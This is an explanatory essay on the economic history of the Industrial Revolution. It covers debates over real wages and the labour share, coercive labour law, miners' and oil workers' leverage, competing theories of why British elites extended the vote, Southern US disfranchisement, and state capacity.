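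Nobody has found a document that explains why Ricardo changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson point to events after he entered Parliament in 1819. He sat on a committee that heard evidence about poverty, and that August troops attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers, who were demanding political reform in Manchester. At least eleven people died in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Ricardo already knew Barton's reasoning, so it seems plausible that events persuaded him. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors read the new chapter more cautiously, and think Ricardo still expected machines to raise the demand for labour in the long run.

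### Did workers in general lose?

Cotton accounted for only about 1% of British national income in the early 1780s and 7% to 8% in 1811 to 1813. The weavers' losses are not seriously disputed, but economists have argued for a century about how everyone else fared.

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) makes the best-known case that workers in general missed out on the gains from growth. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers, and Allen concludes that Engels was largely right about the period he described. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

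| Period | Growth of output per worker, % a year | Growth of real wages, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

Allen estimates that the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. Using each year's prices instead of constant prices, he finds a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. Boix reports a larger drop, from around 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845. Meanwhile, the rate of profit roughly doubled, from near 10% a year to more than 20%.

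Allen explains the pause in wage growth without reference to bargaining power. New inventions created a demand for capital in the form of machines, mills, and houses for the workers who moved to the mills. Employers could not easily substitute extra workers for this capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, which means that when labour became 10% cheaper relative to capital, firms used only about 2% more labour per unit of capital. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment had to come from landlords and, above all, capitalists, who saved about a fifth of their profits. Profits therefore had to grow before the country could build what the new technology required. By the middle of the century capital had caught up, and wages began to rise with output.

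To test the model, Allen set its parameters using the division of income in 1770 and 1860 and simulated the years between. The simulation reproduced both the long stagnation of wages and the date they started to rise. That is good evidence that capital accumulation could have produced the stagnation, though other mechanisms might produce the same pattern.

Other economists dispute the facts that Allen set out to explain. Much of the disagreement is about prices. Gregory Clark finds that real wages grew by 51% between 1815 and 1851, while Allen finds 25%. They largely agree about how many shillings workers earned, but Clark's index shows prices falling faster after 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, partly because Clark at first gave bread a very low weight, based in part on a political pamphlet from 1734. Clark later raised the weight but kept a bread price series that Allen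 had also criticized. All of these real wage series are flat before 1815.

Koppl (2024), in *On Democracy and Capitalism*, argues that workers benefited from the start. He notes that even Charles Feinstein, whose figures Allen relies on, found that the earnings of fully employed workers rose by 35% between 1790 and 1850, not far below the 42% that the optimist J. H. Clapham reported in the 1920s. Feinstein reduced his figure to 25% to allow for unemployment, and he described his own adjustments as impressionistic. Koppl is right that these adjustments are weak, but his comparison does not show that the gains came early, because it runs to 1850 and includes years in which Allen also finds rising wages.

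Koppl also disagrees with Boix about health. Boix cites research showing that life expectancy in industrial towns did not return to its eighteenth-century level until the 1870s. Koppl replies that in England as a whole it rose from about 34 years in 1761 to 41 in 1871. Both may be correct, because towns could have become deadlier while the countryside became healthier. Koppl accepts that English workers were probably getting shorter, which usually means children were eating worse or falling ill more often.

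Another objection concerns how much people worked. Most wage series start from a day's pay and assume a number of working days. *Unreal wages?* instead uses payments to workers hired by the year, and finds that the older method underestimates labour incomes during the Industrial Revolution. It attributes this to an "industrious revolution", in which people worked more. Families who earned more by working more days had higher incomes, but were not necessarily paid more for each day's work.

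Crafts challenges the idea that capitalists took the gains, finding that the labour share changed little even though output per worker grew faster than what wages could buy. Both can be true because workers did not mainly buy what they made. If cloth becomes cheaper while bread and rent do not, wages can keep pace with the value of what workers produce but buy hardly any more food or housing.

ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, summarizes Crafts's figures: between 1770 and 1820 wages rose by 12% and output per worker by 16%. On these figures, workers missed out on little because there was little growth to share. Robert Atkinson of the same think tank makes this his strongest point against comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution. In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), he adds that bad harvests and the debts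 of the Napoleonic Wars held living standards back, and cites research that found large material gains after 1820. But 1820 was half a century after Arkwright's patent, so gains that began then do not refute the claim that workers waited about fifty years. He also suggests distrusting the phrase "Engels' pause" because of who Engels was, which has no bearing on Allen's data.

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute stagnant wages to rapid population growth, which put more workers on the market. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) suggests that even slow wage growth may count as a good outcome given how fast the population grew. The population explanation is a serious rival to Allen's account and weakens the case that machines were to blame, but it still fits the view that workers lacked bargaining power, since a growing supply of workers makes each of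 them easier to replace.

### The law on the employer's side

British law also made it hard for workers to bargain. Under the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, magistrates could jail workers for up to three months if they joined together to demand higher wages or shorter hours. The 1800 act forbade employers to combine as well, but the authorities did not enforce that part. In 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime to break the stocking frames that textile workers blamed for low pay.

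Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, but after a wave of strikes it restricted unions again in 1825. The 1825 act let workers meet to discuss wages and hours, but its vague ban on "molestation" and "obstruction" exposed strikers to prosecution. In 1834 a court sentenced six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation to Australia. They had formed a union and were charged with swearing a secret oath.

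Employers more routinely used the Master and Servant laws. A worker who left before his contract ended committed a crime, and a magistrate could send him to prison with hard labour, while an employer who broke the same contract usually faced only a civil claim for money. These rules lasted until 1875, well into the period when British wages were rising.

In *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013), the economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman studied how employers used prosecutions against workers. They reasoned that workers are most tempted to leave during booms, when rival employers offer more, so prosecutions should rise in booms if employers used the courts to keep workers. They compared yearly prosecutions across districts that specialized in textiles, iron or coal, and used changes in the prices of those goods to identify booms and slumps.

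British employers prosecuted more workers for breach of contract when demand for labour rose. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, employers could no longer threaten workers with prison and had to offer more money. Wages grew more in counties that had prosecuted more workers, and wages everywhere responded more strongly to booms.

Naidu and Yuchtman also suggest that the threat of prison let workers credibly commit to staying. An employer who knew his workers would stay in good years could afford to keep paying them in bad ones, so some workers may have accepted lower but steadier wages. Since most workers could not vote on the law, it is hard to tell how many would have chosen this bargain.

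The statistical results are less secure than they first appeared. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on “Coercive Contract Enforcement”*, reproduced the original tables and then changed the method in several reasonable ways. One test compared breach-of-contract cases with other prosecutions, because booms may have made the courts busier overall. Another allowed for good and bad years specific to each region. Both weakened the findings, and the results held up in half of the checks. The law plainly gave employers a powerful threat, but the evidence that they used it more in booms is only moderately strong.

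### Why wages rose after about 1850

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the improvement to new tasks and workers' new power. Railways, which spread from the 1830s, needed drivers, signalmen, clerks and engineers. Later, manufacturers copied American methods that relied on standard parts and made unskilled workers more productive. Factories hired more people to design, repair and keep accounts. Over the same decades, more people gained the right to vote and unions gained legal recognition.

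The timing suggests that legal rights did not start the rise in wages. Allen estimates that real wages grew by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, but Parliament did not give unions a secure legal status until 1871, and did not allow peaceful picketing or end imprisonment for breach of contract until 1875. New tasks and capital accumulation fit the timing of the wage growth better.

Bargaining power may have mattered more from 1860 to 1900, when real wages grew faster than output per worker and the labour share recovered to its late eighteenth-century level. Unions cannot account for all of the gain, because cheap American grain also lowered the price of bread from the 1870s. But by the end of the century they had spread beyond skilled craftsmen. In 1889 London dockers, mostly casual labourers, stopped the port for about a month and won sixpence an hour. Union membership grew from about 1.5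 million in the early 1890s to about 4 million in 1913.

Boix argues more broadly that relations between workers and owners depend on the kind of labour that capital needs. He distinguishes three periods, typified by Manchester, Detroit and Silicon Valley.

Factories in Manchester split a craftsman's job into simple steps that an untrained person could do. The chemist Andrew Ure, who admired the system, wrote in 1835 that the aim of every improvement in machinery was to do away with human labour or make it cheaper, for instance by replacing men with women and children. In American manufacturing, the share of skilled workers fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. Boix thinks low wages and sharp conflict made full democracy unacceptable to those in power.

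His figures on inequality do not fit the Manchester story neatly. The richest fifth of Britons received 57% of income in the eighteenth century, 63% in 1801 and 58% in 1867. Most of the rise came before 1801, when few people worked in factories, and some of it had reversed by 1867.

In Detroit, electric motors and the assembly line created demand for semi-skilled workers who could read instructions and install or repair machines. The share of common labourers in American iron and steel fell by half between 1910 and 1931. Large firms also needed office staff, and white-collar employees rose from 15% of the manufacturing workforce in 1920 to 30% in 1970. Average earnings in American commerce and industry grew by 69% between 1913 and 1937 and more than tripled by 1975. Boix reports that the average annual wage in the car industry doubled from $802 in 1914 to over $1,600 in 1924. American consumer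 prices rose by about 70% over those ten years, so the real gain was probably less than a fifth.

The assembly line also made strikes more effective. Each step depended on the one before, so a small group could stop the whole line. In December 1936, General Motors workers sat down inside two car-body plants in Flint, Michigan, and refused to leave. The company could not bring in replacements while strikers occupied the plants, and its national output soon collapsed. After 44 days it recognized the United Automobile Workers union. The strikers also benefited from a 1935 federal law that guaranteed the right to organize, and from the Michigan governor's decision not to use troops to clear the plants.

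In Boix's third period, which he calls Silicon Valley, computers benefit highly educated workers and take over the routine tasks that once gave semi-skilled people a good living. Income inequality has grown, and Boix links this to the strain in rich democracies. He thinks governments of rich countries still have considerable room to compensate those who lose, for example through public spending.

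### Coal miners and oil workers

Boix's theory concerns how useful workers are in production, while the political theorist Timothy Mitchell focuses in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) on who can interrupt the energy supply. Mitchell argues that workers who mined and moved coal won many of the gains of mass democracy in Europe and North America between the 1880s and the mid-twentieth century, including the vote, the right to form unions and social insurance.

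Coal workers were well placed to strike because of how coal was mined and transported. Miners worked underground in small groups, where managers could not easily watch them. The coal then travelled along a few railway lines to ports, factories and power stations, so workers could cut off a city's supply by stopping work at a few points on the route. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could also support one another, and in 1914 British unions in mining, railways and transport formed a Triple Alliance to do so.

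In Mitchell's account, oil workers had less leverage than coal miners. Oil comes up under its own pressure or with pumps, so producing a given amount of energy takes far fewer people. They work above ground, where supervisors can see them. Pipelines replace railwaymen, and a tanker can change course if strikers close a port. Mitchell argues that after 1945 American planners helped Western Europe switch from coal to oil, partly to weaken its militant coal unions.

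The argument explains why miners had influence out of proportion to their numbers, but a chokepoint is useful only if workers can act together to control it. The Triple Alliance failed in April 1921, when railwaymen and transport workers decided not to strike in support of the miners. In 1926 other British unions struck alongside the miners, but called off the general strike after nine days. The miners stayed out for months longer and lost. Before the strike of 1984–85 the government had stockpiled coal, and the miners lost again.

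Coal has also powered states that gave workers little say. The Soviet Union relied on it, and China mines far more than any other country. In *Carbon Technocracy*, the historian Victor Seow studied the huge Fushun colliery in Manchuria under Japanese and then Chinese rule. He found that managers used open-pit mining, machinery and close supervision, and that coal served the ambitions of strong states. The danger Mitchell's miners posed therefore depended partly on how a company laid out its mine and whether the police let workers organize.

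In *Fossil Capital* (2016), Andreas Malm reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about British cotton, arguing that coal strengthened employers decades before miners could use it against them. Water was often a cheaper source of power than steam in the early nineteenth century, but many fast-flowing rivers were in remote valleys, where mill owners had to attract workers and house them. Steam engines let them build in towns, where they could find plenty of people used to factory work and replace any who caused trouble.

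Oil workers have sometimes had great leverage as well. In the autumn of 1978, strikes in Iran's oil fields and refineries cut production to a fraction of its normal level and deprived the Shah's government of its main income. The Shah left the country in January 1979. The strikers helped bring down his dictatorship, but another authoritarian government replaced it.

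## Why ruling elites extended the vote

Strikers could win better pay and sometimes help bring down a government, but the vote gave people a regular say in who governed. In Britain, members of Parliament elected by a small electorate repeatedly chose to enlarge it, although they could expect the new voters to want policies that would cost the rich money. Scholars have attributed these reforms to fear of revolution, the ambitions of manufacturers, the need for better public services, competition between parties, and war.

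### Why money alone could not calm the poor

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites shared power because they feared revolution and the poor would not have believed a promise to share income instead. In their model of blocked technology, by contrast, rulers distrust promises from the citizens.

Suppose a country has an income of 100 a year, of which ten rich people receive 60 and ninety poor people receive 40. Only the rich can vote. The poor could seize everything in a revolution, but the fighting would permanently reduce the country's income to 60 a year. The poor would then gain 20 a year and the rich would have nothing. The rich can therefore prevent a revolution only if the poor expect to gain at least 20 a year without one.

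The poor can revolt only when they are organized and the government is weak, which might happen one year in four. The rich would gladly pay 20 in that year, but nobody could make them pay in the other three, so the transfer would average only 5 a year. Paying more in the dangerous year helps only a little, because the model has a ceiling on taxes, above which people move their work out of the taxed economy. The table assumes that the state can take at most 40 a year from the rich and that income next year is worth as much as income now.

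| Outcome | Average yearly income of the poor | Average yearly income of the rich |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 40 | 60 |
| The rich pay 20 in one year out of four | 45 | 55 |
| The rich pay 40 in one year out of four | 50 | 50 |
| Revolution | 60 | 0 |
| The poor can vote, and tax the rich 40 every year | 80 | 20 |

The rich would prefer any of the first three outcomes, but the poor would revolt rather than accept them. The rich therefore extend the vote, which prevents a revolt because poor voters would still set taxes after the threat had passed.

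In the model, if the poor could threaten revolution in three years out of four, payments of 40 in those years would average 30 a year. That is enough to keep the peace, so the rich could keep political power. A strong workers' movement may therefore win welfare but not power. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe and introduced social insurance in the 1880s, decades before its parliament could choose the government. German men over 25 could already vote for that parliament, so the elite withheld control of ministers rather than the vote.

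Industrial growth matters in the model because it can widen inequality. If only people above a certain income can afford to invest, the incomes of the rich rise while those of the poor stagnate. Suppose the income of the rich grows from 60 to 160 and the poor still receive 40. A revolution that destroys the same two fifths of the economy now leaves the poor with 120, a gain of 80, compared with 20 before. Growth that reaches the poor has the opposite effect. South Korea redistributed about half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, partly out of fear of communism. Both then grew very fast and remained fairly equal, and neither became a democracy until the late 1980s.

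One weakness of the argument is that the rich have a reason to delay extending the vote if the poor expect to win it at the next crisis, because a single payment may then satisfy the poor for now. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) have also published a correction to the paper's main formal result. A more serious problem is that the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to middle-class householders but not to the poor. In the basic model, a partial extension like this does not work as a promise of redistribution, because the new voters are too few to set taxes that benefit the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest adding a middle class to the model to explain Britain's gradual reforms.

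Acemoglu and Robinson's historical evidence for the 1832 reform is the unrest that preceded it, from the machine-breaking of 1811–1816 to the farm riots of 1830, and the words of Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it. Grey said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In a comment on the passage, the economist Martin Osborne (2017) argues that they misinterpret Grey. Grey had also favoured reform since the 1790s, so fear in 1830 cannot fully explain his views, though it may have helped him persuade others.

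### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

Unrest and reform might both result from something else, such as a bad harvest, so it is hard to prove that one caused the other. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, found an unusually good opportunity to test the link in England's Swing riots. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to destroy the threshing machines that took away their winter work. The riots spread across southern and eastern England, and the rioters burned haystacks and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". The violence peaked in November and died down by the spring.

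Britain held a general election in the summer of 1830, before most of the riots, and another between April and June 1831. Grey called the second because his reform bill had only just survived in the Commons, and the election became in effect a referendum on the bill. Grey's party, the Whigs, and a few Radicals supported reform, while most Tories opposed it. In the average English constituency, reformers won 42.9% of the seats in 1830 and 56.6% in 1831.

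Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. The average was 9.5, but 35 constituencies had none. After controlling for earlier election results, occupations, the type of seat and the influence of local patrons, they found that each additional riot nearby was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. Constituencies with at least 12 riots moved about 5.2 points further towards reform than those with at most one. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half of the national swing of 13.7 points, although it is closer to two fifths. When they instead paired each constituency that had more than one riot with a similar one that had at most one, the riots accounted for roughly three quarters of the swing.

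These comparisons could mislead if riots were more common in places that were changing their politics for other reasons. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used the way the riots spread. The riots began at the village of Sevenoaks and moved outwards along the roads, as labourers saw or heard what their neighbours had done. Aidt and Franck measured how many days it took to walk from Sevenoaks to each constituency, at 30 kilometres a day. Economists call such a measure an instrument, meaning something that affects the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

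A constituency one day's walk further from Sevenoaks had about one riot fewer, and the reformers' share of its seats was about 2.6 points lower. If distance mattered only because of the riots, each riot raised the reformers' share by about 2.5 points, five times the first estimate. This seems very large, because with 9.5 riots in the average constituency it implies a gain of 24 points, and that the reformers' share would have fallen without the riots. The smaller estimates are easier to believe, and even they suggest the riots helped the reformers considerably.

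Distance from Sevenoaks might also affect elections in other ways, since places near Sevenoaks are near London. Aidt and Franck allowed for links to London, access to markets and the kind of farming in each area, and the result remained. Neither the riots nor the distance predicted the outcome of the 1830 election, as expected if the riots were the cause. However, once Aidt and Franck also allowed for latitude and longitude, distance predicted the riots too weakly to give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect, though a test designed for this situation still detected an effect.

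The rioters were landless labourers who wanted higher wages, and the act did not give them the vote. It increased the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to only 4–6%. Aidt and Franck think that voters who had seen burning farms feared that discontented middle-class reformers might one day lead the poor, and wanted to win those reformers over. This would explain why a partial reform could reduce the danger. In this account, unlike in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich split their opponents and promise nothing to the poor.

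Aidt and Franck think the bill could have failed at five points, including the election. They accept that the riots do not explain why Whig leaders wanted reform, and that Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually without the riots, though not in 1832.

### A majority of one

On 22 March 1831, before the election, the Commons had approved the general principle of the bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, used this vote to compare fear of revolution with peaceful pressure and self-interest as explanations for members' support. Most members voted with their party, but among the English members 37 Tories supported the bill and eight Whigs opposed it. Aidt and Franck examined what set these members apart.

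Every 10,000 additional people who attended peaceful meetings or demonstrations for reform in a member's county made him 2.5 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Members whose constituencies sent more petitions for reform were also more likely to support it. Violence in the countryside had no detectable effect. Violence in towns did, but that effect disappeared when Aidt and Franck tested all of these influences together, while the effects of petitions and peaceful campaigning remained. A large peaceful crowd may also frighten a government, so the test cannot completely separate persuasion from fear.

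Members also considered their own prospects. The bill took seats from tiny boroughs and gave some of them to the counties, where landlords had influence over the new tenant voters. County members were 27 percentage points more likely than others to support it, and support was also higher among members whose county stood to gain seats. But members whose boroughs the bill would abolish were not significantly more likely to vote against it.

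The bill had a majority of one, and Aidt and Franck's estimates imply that either petitions or urban violence could have changed the outcome. They estimate that the bill would have won about ten more English votes if every constituency had been at the upper quartile for petitions than if every constituency had been at the lower quartile. The equivalent difference for urban violence is eight to eleven votes.

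The two studies are compatible. Members of parliament spent much of the winter in London and read about the farm riots in newspapers, while voters in market towns were close enough to see the smoke. The riots may have had little influence on the House of Commons in March but much more on the voters who elected the next House.

The new Commons passed the bill by large majorities, but the House of Lords rejected it that autumn. In May 1832 the king refused to create enough new lords to pass it, and Grey resigned. After protests across the Midlands and the North, the king gave way, and the Lords let the bill through to avoid losing their Tory majority. Middle-class political unions organized some of the protests, and their members also urged savers to withdraw gold from the Bank of England. Investors seem to have been worried too, as the political scientists Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt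 found that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the act and fell soon after it passed.

### Manufacturers and sewers

In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that the pressure for reform came mostly from people who were growing rich. Manufacturers and merchants were acquiring more property, and they wanted the vote to protect it from being taxed or regulated by governments in which they had no say. Both this theory and Acemoglu and Robinson's predict that democracy will follow a rise in inequality. For Ansell and Samuels, this is because inequality rises when a new group is becoming rich enough to demand power, while for Acemoglu and Robinson, it is because inequality gives the poor more to gain by revolt. Evidence that inequality rose before a reform therefore does not show which theory is right.

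The act of 1832 fits Ansell and Samuels's theory well. It gave seats to Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds, and votes to people much like the cotton masters. Aidt and Franck found that industrialists were twice as common among MPs who supported the bill as among those who opposed it. The theory explains votes for workers less well. Lord Elcho, a Liberal who opposed reform in the 1860s, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich", and Acemoglu and Robinson found that few middle-class politicians of the time wanted workers to vote. In France in 1848, the mostly middle-class Republicans accepted votes for all men only under pressure from crowds in Paris.

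*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) proposes that many members of the elite gained from a larger electorate, even if nobody threatened them. Suppose that 100 people can vote and that politicians have £1,000 to spend. Sixty voters always support the same side, so politicians compete for the other forty with jobs and favours worth £25 each. A sewer would be worth £15 to every voter, but it would win fewer of those forty votes. If the electorate grows to 1,000, of whom 400 might change sides, the same money buys favours worth only £2.50 each. The sewer now wins more votes, so politicians build it. This benefits the sixty loyal voters, who used to get nothing and are a majority of the original electorate.

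British towns needed sewers. Lizzeri and Persico report that life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s, and that cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Rich people caught it too. Three years after the first Reform Act, Parliament reformed town councils, and local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890. Much of the increase went on water, drains and paved roads. But fast-growing towns would have needed these things whoever could vote, so we cannot tell from a national trend over a century how much the wider franchise contributed.

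If elites extended the vote to avert revolution by promising to share income, transfers to the poor should have risen afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson note that taxes grew from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, though by then Britain had also fought a world war. They add that the share of ten-year-olds at school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Lizzeri and Persico reply that total government spending excluding war was no higher as a share of the economy in 1890 than in 1790. Spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to under 1% for most of the rest of the century.

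The evidence on spending counts against the idea that the act of 1832 was a promise to the poor. It is weaker evidence against the same idea about the later acts, after which direct taxes rose and unions gained legal protection. But the first state pensions came in 1908, four decades after many urban workers got the vote. Lizzeri and Persico say their theory is compatible with some fear of revolution.

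### Party competition in 1867 and 1884

By the 1850s few politicians objected to reform in principle. Between 1852 and 1866 Liberal governments introduced four reform bills and the Conservatives introduced one, but all five failed. According to the historian Robert Saunders, whose book is discussed in Reviews in History's *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867*, the bills failed because each proposed voting qualification would have produced a different electorate and members could not agree on which they wanted. Most hoped to admit some respectable working men without letting workers outnumber other voters.

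In 1866 a group of Liberals joined the Conservatives to defeat the Liberal government's bill to extend the vote. The Conservatives then took office without a majority. Benjamin Disraeli, who led them in the Commons, proposed to give the vote to male householders in the towns who paid local taxes in person. That would have excluded the many tenants who paid them through their landlords. To keep control of the bill, he accepted changes that let these tenants in, and the final act was more radical than the bill he had helped to defeat. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

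Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Disraeli passed the 1867 Reform Act in the hope that grateful workers would vote Conservative. The act increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest, and the party lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson put more weight on an economic downturn and on the Hyde Park riots of July 1866, when crowds broke into the park after the government had banned a reform meeting.

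A party can extend the vote for electoral reasons and still lose an election. Saunders argues that Disraeli wanted to rid his party of the reputation for distrusting the people that it had earned in 1832. Passing the 1867 act himself also allowed him to limit how many seats moved from the counties to the towns. Saunders thinks that the Reform League, a largely working-class organization, made it impossible to delay reform any longer but did not determine what the act contained. Popular pressure may therefore explain why Parliament acted in 1867, while the extent of the reform may have been due to party manoeuvring.

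In 1884 a Liberal government extended the householder's vote to the counties, which roughly doubled the electorate. Bargaining between the parties shaped the result, though Acemoglu and Robinson again emphasize protests. The Conservative majority in the Lords held up the bill until the Liberals agreed to redraw the constituencies, and the leaders of both parties settled the new map in private. Most new constituencies had one member, so Conservative suburbs no longer had to vote together with larger working-class districts. Around four in ten men still could not vote, often because they had moved house too recently or lived with their parents or employers.

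### War and the acts of 1918 and 1928

In 2008 the economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni suggested that rulers share power when they need citizens to fight. Soldiers fight harder if they will benefit from victory, but a ruler who promises them rewards can break the promise once the war is over. Giving them the vote makes the promise more credible. The logic is the same as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, except that the threat is a foreign army rather than a revolution.

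Industrial growth made this kind of bargain more important by changing how states fought. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and attributed the growth of mass armies mainly to railways, which could carry and supply far more men than roads could. In the later twentieth century, long-range and precise weapons made mass armies less useful.

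Britain's act of 1918 fits the theory closely. Parliament introduced conscription in 1916, when many soldiers could not vote because they had not lived at the same address for the past year. The 1918 act gave the vote to men from age 21, or from 19 if they had served in the war. It barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. The electorate almost tripled from under 8 million.

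Conscription did not always lead to a wider franchise, nor was it always necessary for one. Britain passed its first three Reform Acts without it. Prussia conscripted men throughout the nineteenth century but kept its unequal franchise, and Japan had a conscript army for half a century before it gave all men the vote in 1925. The First World War also set off revolutions, so it is hard to separate elites' gratitude to soldiers from their fear of them. Sweden stayed out of the war, but its Conservatives conceded full democracy in 1918 after mass protests and the revolutions in Russia and Germany.

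The act also gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, either themselves or through their husbands. Campaigners had used peaceful and violent methods before the war. Emmeline Pankhurst, who led the more militant campaign, claimed that Parliament granted reforms only under threat. Acemoglu and Robinson think a changed view of women's place in society was more important, since the campaign never threatened a revolution and votes for women did not obviously transfer income from rich to poor. Many of the women who had worked in munitions factories were under 30, so the vote was not simply a reward for war work. The age limit kept women from outnumbering men in the electorate after so many men had died in the war.

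In 1928 Britain's Conservative government lowered the voting age for women to 21, which added about five million voters and made women a majority of the electorate. None of the theories that elites extended the vote out of fear explains this well. By then women had voted in several elections without forming a women's party or voting as a bloc, so the main parties had little reason to resist.

### Reversals outside Britain

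Rulers elsewhere often lacked the time that British governments had to plan their concessions. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined democratizations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice could explain at most about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers tried to prevent democracy but lost control through errors, such as calling an election they expected to win.

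Fear of revolution spread across borders. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues summarize a study of European countries from 1820 to 1938, which found that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. At those odds, a 4% chance of reform in a given year would become about 7%. They also quote the economist Roger Congleton's objection that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform.

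Governments could also take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that they cannot, because parties form around the new voters and make it difficult to exclude them. In France, however, the National Assembly removed about 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, two years after a revolution had given all men the vote. Louis Napoleon seized power the following year and restored the vote, but ruled as a dictator.

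### How the American South took the vote away

The longest reversal took place in the United States, one of the fastest-growing economies of the time. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race. After federal troops stopped protecting Southern Republican governments in 1877, white Democrats used fraud and violence against Black voters, but many Black men kept voting through the 1880s.

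From 1890 Southern states excluded Black voters by law. Mississippi's new constitution that year required voters to pay a two-dollar poll tax and to read a section of the constitution or explain it when an official read it aloud. The wording did not mention race, and officials decided who had passed. The other Southern states adopted similar rules over the next two decades. In Alabama, unpaid poll taxes accumulated from year to year, so a man who first tried to vote in middle age could owe as much as $36, several weeks' wages for a farm worker.

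In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900, and to 1,342 by 1904. The number of registered white voters also fell, from about 164,000 in 1897 to 125,000 in 1900, even though a clause exempted men from the new tests if they, their fathers or their grandfathers could vote at the start of 1867, before Black men in Louisiana had the vote. Across the South, turnout in presidential elections fell from nearly two thirds of adult men in 1888 to under a third in 1904.

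The historian J. Morgan Kousser argued in *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974) that wealthy Democrats led this campaign for partisan as well as racial reasons. In the 1890s the Populists, a party of indebted farmers, challenged them and in some places cooperated with Black Republicans. An alliance of Populists and Republicans won control of the North Carolina legislature in 1894. Democrats regained it in 1898 after a violent campaign for white supremacy, and two years later they added a literacy test and a poll tax to the state constitution.

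Southern landowners gained from disfranchisement. In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012), Suresh Naidu compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where one state had adopted poll taxes or literacy tests and the other had not yet. He estimated that each restriction reduced turnout by 8% to 22%. The number of teachers per child in Black schools fell by 10% to 23%, with no significant change in white schools, and the price of farmland rose.

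The vote had been a credible promise to Black Southerners only while somebody outside the South was willing to enforce it. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but Southern Democrats blocked it in the Senate with the help of some western Republicans. In 1898 the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's voting rules because they did not openly discriminate by race. Cotton mills spread across the Carolinas and Georgia, but this industrial growth did not restore the vote, and most Black Southerners could not vote until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

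## How growth enlarged what states could do

How much power a vote carries depends on what the government can do. In 1832 most English towns had no professional police force, and Parliament had never paid for schools in England. By 1950 the British state taxed most wages before workers received them, ran schools and hospitals, and had conscripted millions of men in two world wars. State capacity is a government's ability to tax, count, police, school and conscript its population. Industrial growth gave both parliaments and dictators much of the money and equipment for it.

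### Reach and arbitrary power

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state, such as landowners, companies and churches. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann imagines a queen with great despotic power but little infrastructural power, who can have anyone beheaded on a whim but has trouble catching people once they are out of her sight. A modern tax office has more infrastructural power and less despotic power, since it can find almost anyone but its director cannot create a tax.

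| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Medieval European kingdoms | Modern capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | The Roman Empire | Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Before industrialization, distance limited every ruler's power. Mann estimates that an army in the ancient Near East could march only 60 to 75 miles without local supplies, and that the limit was still about 100 miles in the early eighteenth century. Emperors could punish a distant province, but they governed it through local notables, who kept much of the power. In the twelfth century, even the strongest European states took less than 2% of national output.

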